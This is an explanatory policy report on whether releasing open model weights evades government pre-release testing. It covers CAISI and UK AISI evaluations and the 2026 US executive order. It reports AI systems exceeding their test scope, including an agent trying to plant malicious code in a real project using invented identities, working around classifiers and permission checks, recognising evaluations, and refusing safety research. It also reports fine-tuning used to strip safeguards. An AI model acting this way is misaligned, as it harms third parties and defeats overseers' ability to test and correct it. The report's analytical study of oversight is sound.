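# Does releasing open model weights bypass government pre-release review of frontier AI?

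## What open weights are and what a pre-release review can do

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model through its servers. The distinction matters for government policy because some governments now examine powerful models before their public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this in the United States under voluntary agreements, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it in Britain. Developers of closed models have let these bodies test some of their strongest models. A developer that publishes its weights may do so without any such testing, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

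### Weights, and where they run

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by setting how it prioritises different parts of its input. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of the two open-weight models has 116.8 billion parameters and took 2.1 million hours of processor time on high-end chips to train. The finished file is 60.8 gibibytes, small enough for a portable drive, and the model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs about 16 gigabytes. Copying the weights costs almost nothing compared with producing them.

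Someone who downloads an open model's weights runs the model on their own or rented machines, so their requests never reach the developer. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Users of a closed model send text to a server and get text back, with the developer's filters, logs and account checks in between.

Access to a model can fall between fully closed and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code are all free to use. At some levels in between, customers can fine-tune a model that never leaves the developer's servers. The report also separates "open-weight" from "open source", since most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some attach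 restrictive licences. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, objects to the open-or-closed division and treats an AI system as a stack of components, including computing power, data, source code and weights, each of which can be more or less open. The weights are the component that matters for pre-release review, because whoever has them can run the model without anyone's permission, though the paper's objection is fair for AI policy in general. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

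### What a developer can still do after release

A closed developer keeps much control after launch. It can retrain the model and swap in the new version for everybody at once, or switch the model off. It can screen requests and answers with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for harmful content. It also sees the traffic, so it can search for misuse, find out who its customers are and close accounts.

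OpenAI used some of these powers in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The update had gone through a pre-launch review, in which the automated tests looked good and the trial users liked it. A few expert testers had said that the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway.

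Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 more abruptly in June 2026, after a US export order barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the model for everyone because it could not check nationalities in real time. Before restoring access on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method of bypassing the model's safeguards in over 99% of cases.

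Control over closed models has gaps. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the prompts that defeat safeguards. Thieves could also take closed weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses most of these powers. Users can delete a filter that ships with the model, and the developer can't see traffic or close accounts. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. OpenAI's gpt-oss card says that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and that the company would have no way to add mitigations or revoke access.

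Developers have little time to withdraw open weights after releasing them. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2 and took it down a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the weights and reposted them on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. Those sites can remove copies too, which deters casual users but doesn't affect copies that people have saved on their own disks.

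An open-weight developer has to build safety into the weights before release, and the methods for doing so are immature. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that when outside teams attack safeguards designed to survive tampering, the best hold for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. They add that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, but a model that never learned about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or a scientific paper.

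Permanence is also one reason people like open weights. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. Users of open weights can keep sensitive data on their own computers and adapt a model to a small language or a narrow task, and outside researchers can examine its internals for flaws. Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of control depends heavily on how dangerous the model is.

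### The steps from training to publication

Developers usually release a model in steps, and a reviewer can come in at any of them. The timing determines how much a bad finding can still change.

| Step | Who can use the model | What a bad finding can still lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's researchers | Different training data or methods, or an end to the project |
| Internal use | The developer's staff and hired testers | Retraining, stronger safeguards, or no release |
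| Trusted-partner access | A few chosen organisations, often working on cyber defence | All of the above, and repairs to vulnerable software before wider release |
| Hosted access | The public, through the developer's servers | Patches, filters, account bans, withdrawal |
| Publication of weights | Anyone who downloads the file | An optional corrected version, and warnings to likely victims |

Few models go through every step. Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners, while Fable 5 went on to hosted access. An open-weight developer can go straight from internal use to publication, or it can release a model in stages. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes its models, proposes early access for vetted defenders, then monitored public access, with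 fine-tuning on the company's own servers as a further stage before the weights are published. The company says the sequence need not end in publication. Casper and colleagues favour staging for much the same reason, since it lets a developer watch for unexpected uses while it can still revise the plan.

There are arguments for reviewing models early. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on licensing powerful models, points out that developers use models internally and try them on a small scale well before launch, which blurs the line between development and deployment, and that a model can leak before anyone deploys it. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary government preview early on, before any trusted partner gets the model.

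A late review of a closed model is worse than an early one but still worth having. A review is worth much less once an open-weight model has been uploaded, because the release can't be undone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) marks this point on a spectrum of release options and concludes that irreversibility makes every pre-release action more important.

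Open weights also change what the reviewer has to test. It makes sense to test a closed model together with its filters, because that is what the public will get. With open weights, the reviewer has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and so has to remove them first and see what the model can do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before release. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models describe no such test.

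### What a government can do with a review

"Review" covers several quite different powers, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

The weakest thing a review can do is give officials information. A developer tells them what it has built or found, so they can prepare. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share its threat reports before publishing them.

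Voluntary testing goes further, because government staff can use the model themselves. They may find flaws that the developer missed, and the developer may fix them. But the testing lasts only as long as the developer agrees to it. *Check Before Launch*, a paper by the US think tank Third Way that argues for compulsory vetting, objects that laboratories can stop working with CAISI at any time.

A government can instead legally require developers to disclose certain facts to officials or the public. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included such reporting requirements, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A disclosure requirement leaves the decision to release with the developer, who can report an alarming test result and publish the model the same day.

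A pre-release review takes the release decision away from the developer only if the reviewer can grant or refuse permission. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes a licence for wide deployment, and possibly another for development. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls approval regulation particularly promising for frontier AI, but notes that a firm might submit fraudulent test data or ignore the conditions of its certificate. For open weights specifically, NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of a 2024 US government report, mentions agency review and approval of model licences before weights are released.

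A regulator can approve a model on the condition that its developer keeps monitoring and patching it. Closed developers can comply but open-weight developers cannot, so a rule that looks neutral may amount to a ban on releasing open weights. Nobel and colleagues make this argument about SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

Compulsory testing is also different from a permission system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework that would require every frontier developer to submit to a CAISI evaluation. CAISI could not block a release, whatever the results, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline.

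A government can also require permission after a model is launched. In June 2026, an order against Anthropic required a licence for any foreign person to access the model (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order came three days after release and had an immediate effect because the model ran on a server that could be switched off.

### What "bypass" can mean

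The claim that open release bypasses government review could be any of four claims.

Bypassing review could mean that the rules exempt open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House's plan for voluntary vetting does so. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, interprets the exclusion as covering both American and Chinese releases. In this case, a model avoids review because it is open, and officials could end the exemption by redrafting the rules.

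Bypassing review could mean that the developer is beyond the country's reach. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A Chinese laboratory with no American operations would be just as hard to force into review if it kept its weights private. Publishing them, however, lets Americans run the model without dealing with the laboratory.

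A developer may also decline a voluntary test, whether its weights are open or closed. An open-weight developer that declines avoids scrutiny, but it does not escape any obligation that a closed developer has.

The remaining possibility is that the review takes place, but publishing the weights removes the chance to act on anything learned afterwards. For example, government staff examine the model, the developer fixes the problems they find and publishes the weights, and then somebody discovers a flaw that everyone missed.

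A single release can fit several of these descriptions at once. A Chinese open-weight model might fall under the American exemption, come from a company that the US government cannot compel, and never have been submitted for voluntary testing. Ending the exemption would change very little in that case, but it might change a lot for an American company with a long record of cooperation.

### One model, released two ways

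Government testers spend three weeks with a hypothetical model, Heron, and find nothing alarming. Its developer releases it on March 1. On March 15 a university group discovers that a certain style of long conversation gets Heron to write working attack code for a common make of hospital network equipment.

If Heron is closed, the developer has a filter against that style of conversation in place by evening. It searches two weeks of logs, finds eleven accounts that used the trick, closes them and alerts the manufacturer. Before the end of the month, it replaces Heron with a retrained version. Any attack code those users saved can still be used, but they can't get more from Heron unless they find a way around these measures.

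Now suppose the developer published the weights on March 1. It can release a corrected Heron, ask hosting sites to delist the original and alert the manufacturer. The developer has no logs, so it cannot tell how many people, if any, used the trick. Hospitals and universities running Heron will probably install the new version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

The government ran the same test in both cases and missed the flaw each time. The power to refuse permission would not have helped on March 1, because the agency had no reason to refuse. On March 15, an agency could have used such a power to order the closed Heron offline. An order against the open Heron would have reached the developer and the hosting sites but left every private copy running. If the testers had found the flaw in February, the developer could have fixed it before either release.

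The harm from the open release also depends on what attackers already had. If other downloadable models could write the same code, Heron adds little danger. The extra danger a release creates beyond what existing models and tools already pose is usually called marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in this risk can add up over successive releases. Keeping Heron closed may only delay attackers' access to similar capabilities. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, a figure Hedlin cites. A few months could be long enough for the manufacturer to fix its equipment, but it could be far too short for hospitals to install the fix.

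Heron had a review, and its developer cooperated. Real releases are rarely that simple. To assess whether one bypassed review, the first questions are whether a closed release of the same model would have gone through a government review and whether the reviewers could have stopped it. Either way, the next question is what the developer or a government could no longer do once the weights were public.

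## How government testing of closed models works

American and British officials test closed models before release because the developers let them. Each developer makes its own agreement with the testers, and what it accepts largely determines what they see, how long they have and what the public hears afterwards.

### The agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first US agreements on research and testing in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

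According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agreements provide for testing before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, but NIST did not say how many took place before a launch. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings, which a company would struggle to arrange itself. Judging whether a model's advice would help somebody build a weapon may require secret information that a company's own staff may not be cleared to see.

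UK AISI, a research organisation in Britain's science and technology department, has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. Most of the tests that outsiders can follow in any detail are therefore British.

By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. President Trump had ordered the federal government in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*).

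### From access to system card

A developer produces many versions of a model before release, and someone has to choose which ones the testers get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Outside evaluators may receive a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both.

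Testers need the version without safeguards to find out what a model can do, because a refusal to write attack code doesn't show whether the model could write it. They also need the version with safeguards to find out how hard it is to get past the refusals and filters that ordinary users will meet. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

Some developers give government testers much more than a model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) includes Anthropic's September 2025 account of its work with government researchers. According to that account, the researchers received systems at several stages of development, configurations that the public never saw, and internal security information. They also worked with early safeguards and data from the company's classifiers while looking for ways around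 them.

CAISI focuses on abilities that matter for national security. UK AISI tests cyber skills and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably pursues the goals people intend. Anthropic's assessments of its models' biology and chemistry abilities show why a developer might want a second opinion. It judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its card for the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic had called the same judgement much less clear than for previous models.

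NIST's announcement mentions no minimum time for a test. US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) asks participating developers to give the government certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Thirty days is a maximum, and a developer that wants to launch quickly has an incentive to offer less.

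After testing, the testers tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to do about it. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements.

The public then gets the system card, the developer's own report on the model. In the card for Mythos 5.1, which is more than 200 pages long, Anthropic says it ran most of the tests itself. Outside testers' findings contribute to its risk assessments and to the decision to launch. In the card's summary, Anthropic credits METR, a non-profit evaluator, with testing whether the model could speed up AI research. It names no government body in the summary or in the introductory section on external testing, but in its card for Claude Opus 5 it lists cyber testing by UK AISI alongside five capability tests.

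Readers can therefore learn whether officials examined a particular model only if the developer says so or the institute publishes its own account, as UK AISI has done for several models.

### Looking for sabotage in a pre-release model

UK AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether it would sabotage research on AI safety. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes the simulated scenarios used, in which the model works as a coding and research assistant inside a leading AI laboratory. AI companies already use their models for safety research, and a model that sabotaged it could make later models less safe without anyone noticing.

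The testers ran the scenarios on the Opus 4.5 snapshot, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, but the Opus 4.5 snapshot and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to engage with safety research.

Refusal is much less worrying than sabotage, because the person who asked for the work can see that it has not been done. But refusal weakens the test, because the testers get no evidence about how the model would have behaved if it had done the task.

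The testers could also read the full chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, for the three Claude models. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they could not do so for GPT-5. When a model produces a flawed experiment, its written reasoning is often the best available clue to whether the flaw was deliberate or an honest mistake. The finding of "no confirmed sabotage" in all four models is therefore weaker for GPT-5 than for the others.

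UK AISI has since expanded the method and applied it to pre-release snapshots of two more models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

### Cyber tests of the Mythos models

UK AISI runs two main kinds of cyber test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find a protected piece of data, the "flag", by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. In a cyber range, the model has to carry out a whole attack, step by step, on a simulated network. Ranges are harder because an attacker who is good at each step can still lose track of how the steps fit together.

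Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, which was probably what officials most needed to know to decide how worried to be. Quinn emphasises this limit in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*

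A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of the same model. According to results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), it completed one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are enough to establish that a model can do something, but not how often. If the attempts were independent, three successes in ten would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Test results can also go out of date quickly. Anyone who relied on the April results in late May would have underestimated the model, even though it was still called Mythos Preview.

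In the next cyber test, in July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network. The model had already gone to trusted partners. The testers left internet access on, which was their standard practice at the time, and turned off the cyber safeguards that protect general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

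UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, which Ticong describes, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer rejected the code. Investigators found no real-world harm, and UK AISI pointed out that the set-up did not resemble commercial use.

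Anthropic accepted that failures in both the security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment, and UK AISI stopped leaving internet access on by default. The test had also revealed a problem that Anthropic's own checks missed, and the company acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag task that the model cannot solve without breaking the rules. Ticong reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in one Anthropic simulation, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour.

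### What a short test can miss

Government testers run a model a few dozen or a few hundred times, while its users will run it millions of times. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 runs, a test of 43 runs, the number Mythos 5 had in July, would have about a 0.4% chance of catching it. Testers would need around 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

While Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5.1 internally, monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses the company monitored. A visiting team with a few weeks and a fixed set of tasks would have been very unlikely to find this behaviour.

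The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, similarly argues that testing before deployment is necessary but cannot be the main means of control. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before its staff began using models widely as agents. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the first Mythos model's most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use.

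Models increasingly recognise tests, a problem that more runs would not solve. Apollo Research (2026), a safety laboratory that evaluates models for developers, warns that a model able to both deceive and spot an evaluation might look harmless during the test and act differently once in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behaviour in such a test weaker evidence than it used to be. It does not show that Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would elsewhere.

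Monitoring might make up for some of this, since a developer can watch what a closed model does in use. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from UK AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### Flaws that developers fixed

Despite these limits, testers find flaws that developers then fix. Anthropic reported in 2025 that findings from government evaluations had informed changes to its defences. Such results are to be expected when skilled attackers are given early versions of safeguards and asked to break them.

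In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them could take remote control of the computer session the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

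CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found these flaws in the released product. The early access helped the testers learn how the system fitted together. The repair reached every user quickly because the product ran on OpenAI's servers. The case therefore supports continuing cooperation under the agreements more than a single inspection before launch.

### Control of access and disclosure

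Developers can refuse testing, which is the most serious criticism of these arrangements. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first letting UK AISI test it. Citing the *Financial Times*, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that comparable US organisations did get access. Anthropic had never before left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing, and the decision prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

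The Cabinet Office, answering for the British government, said that UK AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic. Neither side gave a public reason for the refusal. Ticong points out that UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted it to selected US organisations, so the same restriction on Mythos 5.1 doesn't seem to explain the refusal. The July incident may have played a part, although nobody involved has confirmed this. The break was short, since UK AISI was testing Mythos again before the release of version 5.2 in November.

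Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that the refusal made news because developers normally cooperate. They can also argue that testing can be more thorough when developers consent to it. A developer that trusts the testers may share unreleased safeguards and internal security information, while one under compulsion might supply only what the law requires. I find this a persuasive reason to keep the relationship friendly, but a less persuasive reason to have no fallback, because the developer most likely to refuse is the one with something to hide.

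Testers have good reasons to keep quiet about a method of breaking safeguards until the developer has dealt with it, and some cyber and weapons findings should probably stay secret for much longer. But a developer could state in every system card that a test took place, how long it lasted and which version the testers had, at no risk to security.

The US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published it.

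Critics also worry about the government pressuring its own testers. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had already invited to help manage the centre. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described how staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. By then the centre had no permanent leader, according to ABC News, although it had had a director in May.

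A testing body close to the White House may find it easier to bring a worrying result to someone who can act on it, but it may also find it harder to report one that embarrasses a favoured company. If it publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell which of these is happening.

Private evaluators offer a partial alternative. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, committing themselves to internal controls, stress tests and independent third-party evaluators. The accord is not binding, so it does not solve the original problem, and a company dissatisfied with one evaluator can presumably switch to another.

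### Whether the testers can stop a release

UK AISI has no power to forbid a release. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 on schedule to its chosen partners even though UK AISI had not tested the model. The institute is not asking for that power either. It writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hopes to help the industry develop good practice that could later inform formal standards.

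CAISI's position looks much the same. NIST says the agreements cover evaluation, information-sharing and voluntary improvement, and mentions no power to delay or refuse a launch. A developer could promise in its agreement to wait for the results before launching, but nothing in the announcement suggests that any has.

A bad result can still hurt the developer. CAISI can share what it learns with other parts of the government, some of which have their own legal powers. The export order of June 2026, for example, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Officials can also call a chief executive. A company that depends on government contracts or fears new regulation may well postpone a launch after such a call, though the decision would still be the company's.

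The announcement does not mention open weights either. It describes agreements with developers covering models "before they are publicly available", and does not distinguish models that the public will download from those it will use through a server. OpenAI, which has an agreement, releases both open-weight and closed models. Based on the public description, CAISI could test either kind if OpenAI agreed.

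The leading Chinese open-weight developers are a different matter, since CAISI has tested their models only after anyone could download them.

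## Executive Order 14409 and its exemption for open models

CAISI's agreements do not distinguish between open and closed models. The White House introduced that distinction in August 2026, in an unpublished framework for carrying out Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on June 2. Reporters who spoke to people briefed on the framework say the government wants to test the most capable closed models before release and has left out open models.

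### Federal policy on open weights before 2026

President Biden's 2023 executive order based its reporting requirements on the amount of computation used in training, so planning to publish the weights did not exempt a developer. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the weights, how it guarded them, and the results of its safety tests. But the threshold was high, more than double the roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations that Meta reported using to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024.

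Biden's order also called for a study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published it in July 2024. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and went further in favour of open models. His administration published its AI Action Plan that July. Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the plan as containing more than 90 policy actions. The plan encourages open-weight models, partly because the administration wanted the rest of the world to build on American models. It treats the choice between an open and a closed release as essentially the developer's. Both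 administrations had therefore considered open weights and decided not to restrict them. Biden's administration had little evidence to support restrictions, while Trump's wanted more open models.

### The alarm over Mythos and the abandoned draft

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the White House began to reconsider its opposition to regulating AI. By early May it was weighing an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted to give the government first access to new models but no power to block their release.

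Mythos was not the only cause. The White House's cyber office was also preparing rules under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI models for federal, state and local governments. One source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said this work started before the Mythos release.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on May 20 that the draft order had at least two parts, one on cybersecurity and one on "covered frontier models". Under the draft, laboratories could submit models to the government up to 90 days before public release, but several executives said in WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is At War With Itself Over AI Regulation* that their companies might not be ready to share models so early. The White House then called off a planned signing.

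Trump signed a revised order about two weeks later. It shortened the 90 days to "up to 30" and dropped the draft's reported language about vetting models for national security risks. The newsletter binarybreakaway argues in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* that nothing about vetting or evaluating models remains. That overstates the change, because the signed text still directs officials to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models, though it no longer includes the language about judging whether a model was too risky.

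### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains the rules on frontier models. It gives several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Within the same 60 days, they must also design a voluntary framework through which developers can work with the government on such models.

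The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials. It is not entirely clear what the director determines. Because the sentence directly follows the one about the threshold, it could mean that the director sets the threshold, decides whether a particular model has crossed it, or both. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, emphasises that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency and not to a civilian body such as NIST. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role in section 3. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order.

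Developers may learn little about how the government reaches a decision. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that officials need to share results only "as appropriate", that they have no deadline to respond, and that a developer would find it hard to challenge a decision based on a classified record.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners. The government must protect the developer's secrets.

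The order's 30 days run before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", but many reports describe them as running before public release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), for instance, says developers provide access 30 days before they release a model to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the period correctly.

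The difference can give the government weeks more with a model before its public release. If a developer plans to release a model to partners on September 1 and to the public on October 13, the government could get it on August 2, which is 30 days before the partners but 72 days before the public. The draft's 90 days ran to public release, so the cut may be smaller than it looks. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between the partner and public releases.

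If an open-weight developer skips the partner stage, partners, the public and any attackers all get the model on the same day, when the developer uploads the weights. The government could therefore have at most 30 days with the model under the order.

Nothing in the order excludes such a developer. The text does not mention open weights and defines a covered frontier model only by what the model can do, so an open model above the threshold would qualify.

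### What clause 3(c) rules out

The last clause of section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause covers their development, publication, release and distribution, so it protects a company that uploads weights as well as one that launches a service.

Clause 3(c) prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licensing system, but agencies can still use their powers under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers. A White House official later described the order more broadly, as barring any mandatory federal licensing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of July 8. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable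 in court, so a developer facing such a restriction could not sue on the basis of clause 3(c).

Trump may not have given up much by including the clause. The law and policy journal Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system unless an existing or new statute authorized it, and that the courts would quickly have blocked any attempt.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) interprets the clause as the end, for now, of proposals for an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale. It adds that section 3 still creates part of what such a regulator would need, a government test for whether a model has become dangerous. This is a fair point about cyber attacks, but the order provides no test of whether a model could help somebody make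 a biological weapon, and Congress would presumably want one before requiring a licence.

### The August framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the deadline, but it would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with staff from leading AI companies. *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

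Outsiders know only what they have learned from people who attended or were briefed afterwards. The most detailed accounts are Axios' *Scoop* on the framework's contents and a *Wall Street Journal* report by Ramkumar (2026), *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. Both describe a framework that differs noticeably from the order.

| | Text of the June order | August framework, as reported |
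|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios |
| Open models | No mention | Exempt, according to both Axios and Ramkumar |
| When the government gets a model | While it is under development, up to 30 days before other trusted partners | As close to public release as possible, according to Axios |
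| Security during the review | Protections against leaks and insiders, with no details | Limited employee access, high-security storage and detailed access logs, according to Axios |
| Publication | A classified benchmark, and no requirement to publish the framework | No plans to publish, according to Axios |

The exemption for open models therefore comes from the framework alone. Officials narrowed the category without a new order, and they could presumably widen it in the same way. Axios also reports that the framework explicitly states that nothing in it should restrict open models once developers have released them.

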